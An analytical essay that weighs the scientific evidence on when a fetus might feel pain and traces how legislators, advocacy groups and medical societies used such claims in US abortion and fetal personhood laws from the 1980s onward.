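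According to *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*, a European review of the slaughter of pregnant livestock, the neonatologist Carlo Bellieni and his colleague Giuseppe Buonocore interpret the same data differently, arguing that a dramatic rise in stress hormones that anesthesia abolishes should count as evidence of pain. It is some evidence, since a fetus with no such response would be much less likely to feel pain. But Norton and colleagues note that babies with anencephaly and adults in vegetative states also respond physiologically to harmful stimuli, so a hormonal response cannot distinguish a fetus that feels pain from one that doesn't.

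### Recordings from preterm babies

If pain requires a working cortex, the useful evidence comes from recordings of the cortex's electrical activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records this activity through the scalp, and researchers use it on premature babies because their scalps are accessible. Before about 27 weeks of postconceptional age, the recordings are mostly discontinuous and the two halves of the brain are not synchronized. At 29 weeks the cortex responds consistently to stimulation, although the test follows a spinal cord tract that doctors don't use to check pain pathways. A pattern of wakefulness appears at about 30 weeks.

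Fitzgerald places the main change at 30 to 31 weeks, when activity in the cortex goes from mostly spontaneous to driven by sensory input. Norton and colleagues cite one study in which the cortex did not respond differently to a heel prick and a touch until the equivalent of 35 weeks of gestation.

None of these recordings detects pain, because there is no EEG pattern specific to it. Some babies with anencephaly have EEG activity, and patients in a vegetative state can have a waking EEG. A baby might also feel pain before its brain responds differently to a prick and a touch.

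Norton and colleagues also warn that findings in newborns "cannot be extrapolated to the fetus". They direct this warning at people who infer fetal pain from the behavior of premature babies, but it applies equally to evidence their allies use. Lee and colleagues' date of 29 to 30 weeks comes from recordings of premature babies, as does much of the RCOG's case for 28 weeks. If findings in these babies don't apply to fetuses, both dates lose most of their support.

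Newer studies measure connections between brain regions. Fitzgerald presented one, then under review, that compared babies from below 32 weeks up to term with adults. Connections that register a stimulus's location and strength matured first, followed by those involved in emotion and then those involved in evaluation. This order is relevant to sentience because the emotional part of pain makes it feel bad.

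Norton and colleagues illustrate the point with lobotomy, which its inventor once used to treat pain. After surgeons disconnected the prefrontal cortex, patients could still say where the pain was and how strong it was, but they no longer suffered from it. This is good evidence about mature brains, but it isn't clear that it applies to a brain that has never had those connections.

### The argument that the fetus is asleep

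In 2010 the RCOG also concluded that the fetus is never truly awake, even after the cortex is connected. It said that adenosine, progesterone and prostaglandins in the fetus's blood keep it in a sleep-like state, which can suppress the cortex's response to an intrusive stimulus. Some of the evidence came from fetal sheep.

If a fetus stayed asleep until birth, that would explain why doctors might treat a premature baby's pain while doubting that a fetus of the same age feels any. It would also answer the argument in *The fetal pain paradox* that doctors should trust the same signs in both.

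The argument that fetuses cannot feel pain because they are asleep or sedated in the womb has not held up well. Dominsky and Solt cite observations by Bellieni and colleagues that fetuses are awake 9 to 21 percent of the time in the last weeks of pregnancy, and that vibration or the mother's voice can rouse them. Sleep and sedation are also not the same as pain relief. *Fetal analgesia* (Bellieni, Doheny and colleagues, 2024) calls the idea refuted and notes that the RCOG did not mention it in 2022.

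The loss of this argument is not evidence of fetal pain. The observations of wakefulness come from the end of pregnancy and reveal little about a fetus at 20 weeks. But without the argument, the RCOG's case rests almost entirely on brain development.

### How the medical bodies chose their dates

Lee and colleagues argued that pain requires conscious recognition of a stimulus, and that consciousness requires working thalamic fibres that reach the cortex. These fibres first show signs of working at 29 to 30 weeks, so pain is unlikely before the third trimester. According to The Vindicator's *JAMA Conflict of interest possible in report on fetal sensations*, Lee's article did not mention that one of its five authors directed an abortion clinic and that the lead author had once worked for the abortion rights group NARAL. The article should have disclosed these ties. They don't change the anatomical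 findings, which came from other laboratories, but they could have affected how Lee and colleagues weighed them.

The RCOG has moved its threshold for fetal pain both earlier and later. According to spiked's *Abortion is more than a scientific issue* (2010), the college's 11 experts concluded in 1997 that the necessary connections do not develop before 26 weeks of gestation. In 2010 a new committee chose 24 weeks, reasoning that connections from the skin to the cortex are not intact before then and that most neuroscientists think the cortex is necessary for pain. In 2022 the college concluded that pain is unlikely before 28 weeks. It also changed its wording, from saying that a fetus "cannot" experience pain to saying that pain is "unlikely".

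Norton and colleagues hold that feeling pain requires nociceptors, a cortex able to interpret the signal, and intact pathways between them. They estimate that these pathways are in place at about 25 weeks of gestation, and they treat 24 to 25 weeks as the earliest age at which awareness of pain is developmentally plausible. They do not claim that pain begins then, because they think the links within the cortex are still too immature.

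In 2025, the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine reaffirmed the guidance of Norton and colleagues. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorses it, and the RCOG supports it. Advocates sometimes cite these organizations as separate authorities, which overstates their independence. Norton and colleagues cite both Lee and colleagues and the RCOG's 2010 report for key steps in their reasoning.

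### Whether pain needs a cortex

Stuart Derbyshire, who had helped write the RCOG's 2010 report, and John Bockmann argued in a 2020 paper that neuroscience could no longer rule out pain before 24 weeks of gestation. The two hold opposite views on the morality of abortion.

Derbyshire and Bockmann began with the cortex. One patient still felt pain after extensive damage to cortical regions that researchers usually associate with it. In another study, people born unable to feel pain showed activity in the same regions when researchers applied harmful stimuli. Derbyshire and Bockmann took this as a sign that pain can occur despite damage to these regions, and that the regions can be active without pain.

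They added that the subplate might be enough for pain even if pain requires something like a cortex. In ferrets, sounds trigger activity in the subplate, which is organised by pitch in a similar way to the mature auditory cortex. If touch develops in the same way, the thalamic fibres that reach the human subplate at about 12 weeks might carry a usable signal.

Salomons and Iannetti (2022), whose own experiments were part of this evidence, responded in *Fetal pain and its relevance to abortion policy*. They had studied the "pain matrix", a set of brain regions that becomes active when people are in pain. They found that harmless sights and sounds also activate it, and that it is active even in people who cannot feel pain. These findings show that activity in these regions doesn't prove pain, but they don't show that pain can occur without the regions.

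The patient with brain damage is a better example, but he still had large parts of his cortex, including areas that process touch. Researchers tested him nearly three decades after his injury, so other regions might have taken over the functions of the damaged ones. His case suggests that pain can occur without particular cortical regions, but not that it can occur without any cortex.

Salomons and Iannetti are more convincing about the studies they discuss. But they also conclude that a fetus cannot feel pain before its cortex develops, and for that they rely on a long-standing consensus that no experiment has tested directly. Dominsky and Solt mention babies with severe malformations of the cortex, whom some researchers believe to have rudimentary feelings or states of arousal. These babies can't describe what they feel, so observations of them have the same weakness as observations of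 a fetus.

The subplate argument is weaker. Lee and colleagues noted in 2005 that no human study had shown working connections between thalamic fibres and subplate neurons, let alone connections that carry information about pain. Fitzgerald says the early connections guide the growth of the cortex and are not yet sensory. Derbyshire and Bockmann's own recommendations are cautious. One of the pair would make pain relief standard in second-trimester abortions, especially after 18 weeks of gestation, when he thinks there is good evidence of a working connection between body and brain. People usually cite their article for a date six weeks earlier.

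Research has not settled when consciousness begins. *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development*, a 2022 review, found only eight relevant papers and concluded from the anatomy that consciousness is rather unlikely before 24 weeks of gestation. In *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), the philosopher Tim Bayne and colleagues reviewed the evidence on infants and favored an onset around birth, perhaps as early as the third trimester, over theories that place it after the first birthday. Dominsky and Solt give no date for the onset. They think early circuits weaken the simple rule that no cortex means no pain, but that nobody has shown these circuits are sufficient for feeling.

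### Raw feeling or self-aware experience

The dispute is also about how to define pain. Under a demanding definition, a person in pain knows that she is in pain, locates it in her body and may fear what it means. In 1999 Derbyshire used a similar definition and suggested that true pain requires about 12 months of development after birth.

Derbyshire and Bockmann propose a minimal sense of pain, an immediate, unreflective feeling without any understanding of what is happening or to whom. In *Terminology matters*, Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi (2024) also ask whether the standard definition from the International Association for the Study of Pain fits fetuses and newborns.

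The minimal sense of pain is the relevant one for questions about sentience, because sentience doesn't require reflection. The demanding sense would exclude newborns and probably most animals, yet few people think hurting them is harmless.

Derbyshire and Bockmann illustrate the minimal sense of pain by comparing the fetus to an animal that has a bodily sensation but might not regard it as unpleasant, or as anything at all. But a sensation that isn't unpleasant is not pain on the standard definition, and it is hard to see whom it harms. They reply that it would be reckless to act as if we were certain the sensation doesn't matter.

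Salomons and Iannetti object to arguments that switch between the two senses of "pain." They argue that an advocate who uses a test for pain that a fruit fly would pass should not then ask voters to imagine the fetus feeling pain as they do. They also grant that a fetus may feel something even if it cannot feel what adults feel. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that a fetus is incapable of pain, unless they mean pain as adults feel it.

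The table shows how the same developmental record produces very different dates.

| What pain requires | Earliest date in weeks of gestation | Weeks after fertilization | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feeling, with the first thalamic fibres in the subplate | about 12 | about 10 | Derbyshire and Bockmann, as a possibility |
| Raw feeling, without a mature cortex | 20–22 | 18–20 | Bellieni |
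| Thalamic fibres in the cortex, as a minimum | 24–25 | 22–23 | Norton and colleagues |
| Raw feeling, with a more developed cortex | 28 | 26 | RCOG in 2022 |
| A cortex that responds to signals and shows wakefulness | 29–30 | 27–28 | Lee and colleagues |
| Self-aware experience | about 12 months after birth | about 12 months after birth | Derbyshire in 1999 |

In *Denying Fetal Pain in The Second Half of Pregnancy*, Bellieni agrees that there is no case for fetal pain at 12 to 14 weeks of gestation, but he objects to doctors who respond by denying it throughout pregnancy. He fears that this denial will deprive premature babies of pain relief.

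The definition of pain explains less of the disagreement than is often assumed. According to Fitzgerald, the RCOG's 2022 reviewers, like Derbyshire and Bockmann, looked for the most immediate and limited experience of pain. The reviewers arrived at a date 16 weeks later because they think the cortex is necessary and want evidence that it works. Different standards of proof explain part of the remaining gap. The RCOG's claim that pain is unlikely before 28 weeks is compatible with Derbyshire and Bockmann's claim that it is not impossible between 12 and 24 weeks.

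Whether Nebraska's finding on anatomy is correct depends on whether pain requires the cortex. If thalamic fibres must reach the cortex, a fetus at 20 weeks after fertilization does not yet have the structures the finding describes. If fibres reaching the subplate are enough, the finding is correct about structure, and legislators could have set the limit earlier.

Few abortions fall within the disputed period. Derbyshire and Bockmann report that in wealthy countries with fairly liberal laws, over 90 percent of abortions occur before 13 weeks of gestation. Norton and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of American abortions occur before 24 to 25 weeks.

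### Why surgeons give a fetus anesthesia

Legislators in Georgia and Nebraska cited the use of anesthesia in fetal surgery as evidence of pain, and the Lozier Institute's *Fact Sheet* makes a similar case. It reports that 37 American centers performed advanced fetal procedures in 2022, argues that their surgeons treat the fetus as a patient, and cites a review that calls objections to fetal pain "obsolete".

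Surgeons have reasons besides preventing pain to give anesthesia during fetal surgery. A fetus that moves can dislodge a needle or tear a vessel, and the uterus has to relax so that surgeons can reach the fetus without setting off contractions. Norton and colleagues explain that a surge of stress hormones narrows the blood vessels of the placenta and reduces blood flow to the fetus, which can slow its heart. The surge can also irritate the uterus and bring on premature labor. Repeated harmful signals may affect how the nervous system develops, even if the fetus feels nothing at the time. When critics wrote to *JAMA*, the San Francisco team replied that anesthesia is right for fetal surgery because the aim is the long-term health of the fetus and newborn (UCSF 2008).

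Some of the drugs given to fetuses during medical procedures don't relieve pain. Doctors may give the fetus a paralytic during a transfusion through the umbilical cord, where the needle touches no tissue with nerves. Dominsky and Solt caution that a paralyzed fetus lies still whether or not it is in pain.

This shows only that a surgeon who doubts fetal pain would still give the drugs, not that the fetus feels nothing. Norton and colleagues, for example, suggest opioids during invasive fetal surgery even though they hold that the fetus can't feel pain at the ages when surgeons usually operate.

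Utah's 2016 law requires pain relief for the fetus during abortion, but Norton and colleagues recommend against it. They grade their recommendation as strong but the evidence behind it as low in quality. Most of the reasons for giving pain relief in fetal surgery don't apply to abortion, since nobody is protecting the fetus's later health. The possibility of pain is the only reason left, and the woman bears the risk. Lee and colleagues explain that a woman would need potentially unsafe doses of fentanyl for enough of it to reach the fetus, and these could dangerously slow her breathing. General anesthesia was once a leading cause of death from abortion.

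Derbyshire and Bockmann draw the opposite conclusion from this contrast. They argue that a fetus may benefit from surgery but not from abortion, so if pain is a real possibility, the moral case for relieving it is stronger in abortion. That seems right, but how much it matters in practice depends on how likely the pain is and how much the pain-relieving drug adds to the woman's risk, and there is little evidence on either.

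The past treatment of newborns is often cited as a warning against overconfidence. As late as the 1980s, many doctors performed invasive procedures on newborns without adequate pain relief. Bellieni and colleagues say these doctors assumed that newborns felt no pain, while Dominsky and Solt say they mainly feared the risks of opioids. In 1987, Anand and Hickey helped change this practice by showing that newborns have strong stress responses, and that babies who receive proper anesthesia have fewer complications and die less often. Doctors could act on those results without proving what the babies felt. An equivalent study of abortion is impossible because the fetus has no later health to measure.

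## Scientists and activists in the legislative record

Legislators got their claims about fetal pain from expert witnesses, advocacy groups and, in the 1980s, a president. Senators had already called scientists as witnesses in 1981, at hearings on whether human life begins at conception.

### The Human Life Bill

In *Roe*, the Supreme Court had said that judges were in no position to speculate about when life begins. Before the testimony, the lawyer Stephen Galebach argued in the winter 1981 issue of the anti-abortion journal *Human Life Review* that Congress could answer the question by statute. According to Time's *The Battle over Abortion*, he took earlier cases as a sign that the Court would defer to Congress on such facts. A statute also needed only a simple majority in each house, while a constitutional amendment needed two-thirds of both houses and the approval of 38 states.

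Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina introduced a bill on this plan, S. 158, and wrote its scientific finding before the hearings began. In the version printed in the Christian Science Monitor's *As legal scholars see it; Court, Congress, and the Human Life Statute* (1981), Congress would find that current scientific evidence showed "a significant likelihood" that human life exists from conception. Henry Hyde, who sponsored a companion bill in the House, told Time that this was "the sort of question Congress is designed to answer, competent to answer, must answer".

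John East, a freshman Republican and protégé of Helms, chaired the hearings, which opened on April 23, 1981. At first he invited only physicians and scientists. His staff turned away J. Philip Wogaman, the dean of a Methodist seminary in Washington, who told the Christian Science Monitor (*To a packed gallery*) that anyone could agree an embryo was alive and human, but that the real question went "beyond science". Democrats on the subcommittee stayed away, complaining that East had refused to call the witnesses they recommended. Orrin Hatch, a Republican opponent of abortion who was to hold the hearings jointly with East, withdrew because he doubted the bill was constitutional, according to Christianity Today.

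Seven of the eight witnesses in the first round supported the bill's premise. Jérôme Lejeune, the French geneticist who discovered the chromosomal cause of Down syndrome, testified that each individual has "a very neat beginning" at conception. Watson Bowes, an obstetrician at the University of Colorado, agreed that a human life begins biologically at fertilization and warned against distorting that fact for social or political ends. Micheline Mathews-Roth, a medical researcher at Harvard, read from textbooks to show that this view was commonly accepted. Hymie Gordon, who chaired medical genetics at the Mayo Clinic, called the start of life "an established scientific fact" that was no longer open to philosophical dispute.

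The eighth witness, Leon Rosenberg, chaired the genetics department at Yale. He said he knew of no scientific evidence on when "actual human life" exists, because the phrase expressed a metaphysical idea. He told the senators to ask their minister, priest or rabbi instead. When East pressed him, Rosenberg said the law should protect human life from viability, which was a moral opinion. He also claimed to speak for most scientists, but offered no evidence for this.

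The witnesses were partly answering different questions. If "human life" means a living organism of the human species with its own genetic makeup, embryologists have a good answer, which Gordon and Bowes gave. If it means a being with a right to life, the genetic facts don't settle the matter. Helms's phrase "actual human life" could mean either, so a scientist who accepted it in the first sense could appear to endorse it in the second.

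Later that month the National Academy of Sciences adopted a resolution against the finding, an intervention Science News reported in *NAS Enters Human Life Bill Debate* (1981). The Academy's members declared that Helms's statement could not withstand scientific scrutiny because it used science to settle a question science cannot answer. They said that deciding when an embryo becomes a person must remain a matter of moral or religious values. The resolution was right about personhood but too sweeping about life in the biological sense, which Mathews-Roth's textbooks did address.

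East responded to the protests by adding hearings with philosophers, theologians and lawyers. *Human Life Begins* (Hall, 1983), an article by a Catholic theologian, counts 57 witnesses in all, 11 for the bill and 11 against it. Clifford Grobstein, one of the later witnesses, objected that a single embryo can split into identical twins some days after fertilization, which suggested to him that no stable individual exists until then.

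The subcommittee's majority replied that a living human being exists from conception even in cases of twinning. That shows something alive and human is present, but not that it is the same individual as either twin. Hall suggested that the first twin might continue while the second begins, as a new plant grows from a cutting. This is possible, but nothing in the biology identifies which twin came first.

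The majority was less careful with other dissenters. Some scientists had written that they did not know when a human life begins, and the majority concluded that they had refused to call the unborn human "regardless of the scientific evidence" because they did not want to value the unborn. Senator Max Baucus, a Democrat, included some of their letters in his minority views. James Ebert, the president of the Carnegie Institution, had objected that egg and sperm are already alive, so life passes from one generation to the next without a starting point. His argument does not rule out that a new organism begins at fertilization, but it is about biology and does not depend on whom he valued.

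Even so, the hearings changed the bill. *The Constitutionality of the Human Life Bill* (Ruf, 1983), a law student's defence of the bill, reprints the version the subcommittee approved. Its first finding was that "the life of each human being begins at conception", and its second was that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take a person's life without due process, protects all human beings. East's subcommittee met part of the Academy's objection by separating the biological claim from the constitutional one. But it also replaced Helms's "significant likelihood" with a flat statement, after hearing testimony that should have made it more cautious.

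Legal scholars on both sides of the abortion question thought the bill unconstitutional. Robert Bork, a former solicitor general who strongly disagreed with *Roe*, warned in Time of "a constitutional crisis" if Congress changed constitutional law in the guise of finding facts. That August, the board of the National Right to Life Committee, the country's largest anti-abortion organization, endorsed the bill in a resolution reaffirming that the organization's ultimate goal was a constitutional amendment (National Right to Life Committee, 1981).

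Helms brought back a revised bill in 1982. Senators Bob Packwood and Lowell Weicker, both Republicans, led the opposition, and an account in the Reagan Library's files describes Packwood's filibuster. The Senate set the bill aside by one vote that September.

The testimony continued to circulate after the bill died. Americans United for Life published the statements of Lejeune, Mathews-Roth, Gordon and a fourth doctor in its own series on law and medicine, and reissued them online in *The Beginning of Human Life* (Lejeune, Mathews-Roth and colleagues, 2021). *Scientists Attest to Life Beginning at Conception*, published by the Christian group Eternal Perspective Ministries, quotes the majority's claim of "overwhelming agreement" among scientists. Neither publication includes Rosenberg's objection or Baucus's minority views.

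*Proabortion media bias distorts government hearing* (Terzo, 2019), written for the National Right to Life Committee's news site, repeats a complaint that the *New York Times* gave Rosenberg too much space when seven of the eight witnesses disagreed with him. But East had chosen the witnesses, so the seven-to-one ratio does not show how opinion was divided among scientists.

State legislators heard the same kind of evidence. In September 1989 Paul Byrne, a neonatologist, spoke to a committee of Connecticut legislators about when human life begins. The American Life League, an anti-abortion group, circulated his statement as *Life Begins at Conception* (Byrne, 1989).

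### Reagan and *The Silent Scream*

Ronald Reagan supported the Human Life Bill's aims without relying on its certainty about when life begins. In 1982 he told religious journalists that people who find a body in the street and can't tell whether it is unconscious or dead do not bury it. He argued that if nobody can determine when life begins, morality requires treating the unborn as alive until someone proves otherwise. National Catholic Register's *The Great Pro-Life Communicator* reprints the remarks.

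This is an argument from precaution, and a minority scientific view is enough to support it. Its comparison is weak because delaying a burial does little harm, whereas having to continue a pregnancy places a heavy burden on a woman. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot settle the question.

Reagan expressed less doubt about fetal pain. In an essay on abortion, which Christianity Today's *President Reagan Authors Antiabortion Article* summarizes, he wrote that doctors "know" the unborn respond to pain, and described abortion by salt solution as an agonizing death that can last for hours. On January 30, 1984, he told a convention of religious broadcasters that doctors confirm that the unborn often feel pain during abortion, "pain that is long and agonizing", according to the Reagan Library (1984) transcript. He gave no gestational age and named no doctor. In the same passage he cited a figure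 of about 4,000 abortions a day, so listeners could easily have assumed that he was describing most abortions, although most take place in the first trimester.

The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), the specialty's main professional body, replied that it knew of no evidence that a fetus perceives pain. Reagan also received a letter of support from 24 doctors. In *Remarks at a White House Briefing for Right to Life Activists*, Reagan (1987) recalled "enraged criticism" of his first speech on the subject, which he dated to 1983, and quoted the doctors' assurance that he stood "on firmly established ground".

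The doctors had written that new techniques demonstrated the fetus's "remarkable responsiveness" to pain, touch and sound. The fetus did move in response, but movement cannot establish the capacity to feel that the doctors also attributed to it. Reagan then suggested that the law should recognize "the medical evidence of 1987", and in his next sentence said that any question about when life begins should lead people to "err on the side of life". He appealed to both settled evidence and uncertainty to support the same conclusion.

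By then the film *The Silent Scream* (1984) had also brought the claim to the public. It shows ultrasound images of an abortion at about 12 weeks of pregnancy. Its narrator, Bernard Nathanson, was an obstetrician who had helped found the abortion rights group NARAL and later turned against abortion. He tells viewers that the fetus pulls away from the instrument and opens its mouth in a scream. In January 1985 Reagan told anti-abortion marchers that he hoped every member of Congress would see the film and act.

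Planned Parenthood, the largest American abortion provider, recruited doctors to review the film. They objected that the movements were reflexes and that changes in the film's speed exaggerated them. Ultrasound can show movement but not pain, so the claim that the fetus felt pain came from Nathanson's narration. Even Carlo Bellieni, who argues that fetuses can feel pain later in pregnancy, sees no case for it at the age of the fetus in the film.

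### Model laws and their stated reasons

*Personhood Seeking New Life with Republican Control* (Will, Cohen and Adashi, 2018) reports that after the federal efforts failed, Americans United for Life and the National Right to Life Committee turned to state laws that restricted abortion step by step. Both groups drafted model legislation for state legislators to introduce, and both took up fetal pain, though they gave different reasons for doing so.

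Americans United for Life presented its model disclosure law as a matter of informed consent. Its lawyers argued in about 2008 that a woman considering abortion has a right to all available medical information, including the possibility that abortion will cause the fetus pain. They added that such laws would serve the state's interest in "developing human life". They advised legislators to amend existing consent laws, because the Supreme Court had upheld a Pennsylvania requirement to offer patients material on fetal development.

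The model would require abortion providers to do the following from 20 weeks of gestation:

- tell the woman that the fetus is "fully capable of feeling pain"
- offer her anesthesia for it
- have her sign a statement that she had received the information and accepted or declined the drug

Providers could omit these steps in an emergency, when the woman's life was at risk, or when the drug would significantly reduce the fetus's chance of survival.

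If a woman has a right to accurate information, she also has a right to know how uncertain it is. The lawyers acknowledged "some debate" over when a fetus can first feel pain, but the sentence they wanted doctors to recite expressed no doubt. They described 20 weeks of gestation as the medical consensus and cited a British research council's report. They did not mention the 2005 *JAMA* review, the most prominent recent study, which had placed the onset of fetal pain in the third trimester.

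They also cited a British survey in which 80 percent of neuroscientists favored pain relief for abortions after 11 weeks. This evidence that experts favored caution is the strongest point in the article. But someone can recommend a painkiller without believing that pain is likely, so the survey does not support telling patients that the fetus is fully capable of feeling pain.

The National Right to Life Committee promoted the bans, and its state policy director, Mary Spaulding Balch, did the most to develop them. A September 2013 press report, excerpted in Hot Air's *The science of fetal pain is more complex than people think*, quotes her arguing that a child waiting for fetal surgery can feel pain, so a child waiting for abortion can too. She wanted to prevent the abortions because she believed the fetus could by then feel pain, rather than have doctors give anesthesia "to have a painless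 death".

Balch held that a fetus's capacity for pain entitled it to protection, even if a drug could take the pain away. But her organization, the National Right to Life Committee, had supported protecting the embryo from the moment of fertilization since at least 1981. The capacity for pain explains when in pregnancy her ban begins, but not why the organization opposed abortion.

Heipt and Littell take a harsher view of this strategy in *Fetal Personhood Creep* (2025). They argue that advocates know most people reject full legal personhood for the fetus, and so pursue it by "surreptitious methods". The record supports the claim that the strategy was incremental more than the claim that it was secret. The National Right to Life Committee stated its ultimate goal in the same resolution that backed the 1981 bill, and Balch explained her purpose to a reporter. The charge of secrecy fits the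 disclosure laws better, since Americans United for Life opposed abortion rights but argued for these laws mainly in terms of a woman's right to choose with full information.

### Experts who testified and experts who changed their minds

Kanwaljeet Anand, known for his research on anesthesia for newborns, was the most important scientific witness for fetal pain. In 2004 he testified for the federal government in trials over the 2003 ban on "partial-birth" abortion. He said that a fetus at or after 20 weeks of gestation would feel severe pain during the procedure. In the New York trial, the doctors challenging the ban offered no expert to rebut him, so his opinion was the only expert evidence on the question. They may have thought pain irrelevant to their main argument, which was about women's health.

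He testified again in November 2005, at a House hearing titled "Pain of the Unborn". Teresa Stanton Collett, the law professor who later defended Nebraska's ban, and Jean Wright, another specialist in the care of sick children, also testified. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist, dissented, arguing that Congress should not require doctors to tell patients something on which experts disagreed. Three witnesses supported the claim and one doubted it, much as in 1981.

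Anand did not go as far as supporting the movement's bans. In later interviews he still thought a fetus could probably feel pain at about 20 weeks after fertilization, but he said doctors could prevent it in the few abortions that take place so late. Legislators continued to cite his research, describing the science accurately but leaving out what he concluded from it.

Maureen Condic, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, took over much of this role. In May 2013 she told a House subcommittee considering the national ban that the spinal circuits for a reflex response to harm exist by about eight weeks, and that connections to the thalamus form between 12 and 18 weeks. She argued that awareness of pain does not require the connections to the cortex that form later, and cited children born without most of their cortex who still seem conscious, though they cannot report what they feel.

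ACOG opposed the 2013 ban and said that a fetus probably cannot perceive pain before the third trimester, relying largely on the *JAMA* review. Legislators therefore had a specialist's testimony on one side and the main professional body's position on the other, and many had no training to judge between them.

Nicholas Fisk was one of two researchers who changed their minds about fetal pain with no obvious political reason to do so. He led much of the London work on fetal stress hormones that Nebraska's legislators and others drew on. He told the 2013 reporter that those results had once made him consider early fetal pain "a major possibility". Later neurological research convinced him that pain "is not possible at all" before 24 weeks. Norton and colleagues also doubt pain before that age but do not call it impossible, and the evidence does not justify Fisk's certainty. Still, he was well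 placed to judge what his own hormone measurements could show, and he stopped treating them as a sign of pain.

In 2006 Stuart Derbyshire was still arguing in the *British Medical Journal* that fetuses cannot feel pain, but by 2020 he and John Bockmann thought fetal pain was possible well before 24 weeks. Derbyshire supports abortion rights, so the change was politically inconvenient for him, which is good evidence that he was sincere but does not make his new view correct.

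Fisk abandoned the idea of early fetal pain, while Derbyshire came to accept it. No state repealed its findings after Fisk's change of view, and no medical society adopted Derbyshire's date. People who cite either man usually cite whichever of his positions they share.

### Whether the evidence came first

Critics of the fetal pain laws often say that legislators decided to restrict abortion first and looked for evidence afterward. The record strongly supports them. Helms drafted his finding before East called a witness, and East's majority made it more definite after hearing dissent. Balch opposed the painless abortions that would have addressed the concern about pain. Reagan drew the same conclusion whether he described the evidence as settled or as uncertain.

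These people may have been sincere. Someone who already opposes abortion can also believe what Anand says about pain, and Anand was a serious scientist. Legislators are not expected to be impartial as judges are, and they routinely call witnesses who agree with them. East's critics had also reached their position before they asked him to hear testimony for it.

A legislature can also legitimately act in good faith on a minority view, especially when being wrong could mean inflicting pain. But a legislator who does so should describe the view as a minority one and choose a remedy that fits the risk. Utah's anesthesia requirement comes closest to such a remedy. Reagan and the lawyers at Americans United for Life failed to describe their view as a minority one, and instead presented a disputed claim as accepted medical fact.

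The most plausible account is that most sponsors sincerely believed in fetal pain, but that their decision to restrict abortion did not depend on that belief. Sponsors who acted mainly on the evidence would have had some reason to reconsider when researchers such as Fisk changed their minds, and there is little sign that any sponsor did so.

The medical societies are open to the same suspicion. ACOG supports legal abortion, and it opposed the bans for reasons unrelated to pain, including the doctor's freedom to treat the patient. It would very probably have opposed them even if someone had proved that a fetus feels pain at 20 weeks. ACOG's opponents also had a fair complaint about the undisclosed ties behind the *JAMA* review, on which ACOG relied.

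Politics most clearly affected ACOG's medical advice in the case of the "partial-birth" method. In 1996 an ACOG panel drafted a statement that it could identify no circumstances in which the method would be the only way to preserve a woman's life or health. Elena Kagan, then a lawyer in the Clinton White House, which opposed a ban, suggested adding that the method might be the best or most appropriate one in a particular case. ACOG included almost exactly those words in the statement it published in January 1997, and opponents of the bans later relied on them in court.

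When senators asked Kagan about this at her Supreme Court confirmation in 2010, she said the sentence reflected what ACOG's doctors already believed. That may be true, since a method can be the best choice without being the only one. But readers took the statement as the doctors' independent judgment and did not know that a White House lawyer had suggested the wording.

The societies' dates for fetal pain look less political than this. In 2010, Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists moved its threshold earlier, to 24 weeks, which a body that only wanted to protect access to abortion had no reason to do. But 24 weeks was also Britain's general legal limit for abortion, so the change did not threaten the law.

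Critics can also check the societies' reasoning more easily than the legislators' findings, because the Royal College and the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine published their arguments with references. Derbyshire and others criticized those arguments point by point. ACOG's preference for legal abortion is a reason to read its summaries of the evidence just as critically.

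## Fetal personhood measures and what followed from them

A personhood measure applies throughout pregnancy, whereas a pain-capable ban applies only from a set week. Its drafters define a person by human descent, usually as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* at any stage of development, so a frozen embryo a few days old qualifies as fully as a newborn does. No discovery about nerves or the cortex could change who qualifies. Many abortion opponents prefer this definition because, they argue, a right to life that depended on feeling pain would exclude an eight-week fetus and might exclude a patient in a coma.

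The law professor Jill Wieber Lens (2025) points out that the phrase "fetal personhood" combines the claim that a fetus is a person with the claim that this person has rights. Legislators have mostly copied each other's definitions but attached very different rights to them.

### Embryos, crime victims and dependents

In 1986 Louisiana gave legal standing to embryos outside the womb. The law, which the LSU Law Center reprints, classified a human egg fertilized in a laboratory as "a juridical person", the same category as a corporation. The clinic had to give the embryo an identification so that it could sue or be sued. Neither the clinic nor the couple could own it, and nobody could intentionally destroy it if it was viable. If the couple gave up their rights, another married couple could adopt it. Judges had to settle disputes in the embryo's best interest.

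The legislators also limited the embryo's legal status. An embryo could inherit nothing unless it developed and was born alive. One that stopped developing for 36 hours, unless it was frozen, was no longer a person. Doctors who acted in good faith were not liable to the embryo. Its status as a person ended at implantation, after which it had only the rights that other laws gave the unborn. A frozen embryo in Louisiana therefore had clearer protection from destruction than the same embryo a week after transfer to the womb. This makes little sense as a theory of persons, but it fits the law of the time, because *Roe* protected a woman's decision to end a pregnancy and an embryo in a laboratory is not part of one.

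The Unborn Victims of Violence Act of 2004 made it a separate federal offense to kill or injure a "child in utero" while committing any of more than 60 other federal crimes. It defined that child as a member of the human species at any stage of development "who is carried in the womb". The offender need not know that the woman is pregnant. The House passed the bill 254 to 163 and the Senate 61 to 38. Before the final vote, senators rejected, 50 to 49, an alternative from Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, that would have punished the attacker about as severely but treated the woman as the only victim. The dispute was therefore over whether the law would name a second victim. The act exempts abortions the woman consents to, medical treatment, and anything the woman herself does.

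Georgia's legislators went further in the Living Infants Fairness and Equality (LIFE) Act of 2019. They rewrote the state's general definition of a natural person to mean "any human being including an unborn child", and then listed some of what followed:

- A parent can claim a fetus with a detectable heartbeat as a dependent on a state tax return. For 2022, the first year the law was in force, the exemption was $3,000.
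- The state must include such a fetus in "population based determinations" unless another law provides otherwise. Federal law governs the census, so this can apply only to counts that Georgia makes itself, and officials have no ordinary way to count early pregnancies.
- A court can order the father to help pay the medical costs of the pregnancy.

The same Georgia act bans most abortions once a doctor can detect a heartbeat, at about six weeks. Before then a woman may legally end the pregnancy, even though the act already classes the embryo as a natural person. The act also allows abortion until 20 weeks of gestation in cases of rape or incest that the woman has reported to the police.

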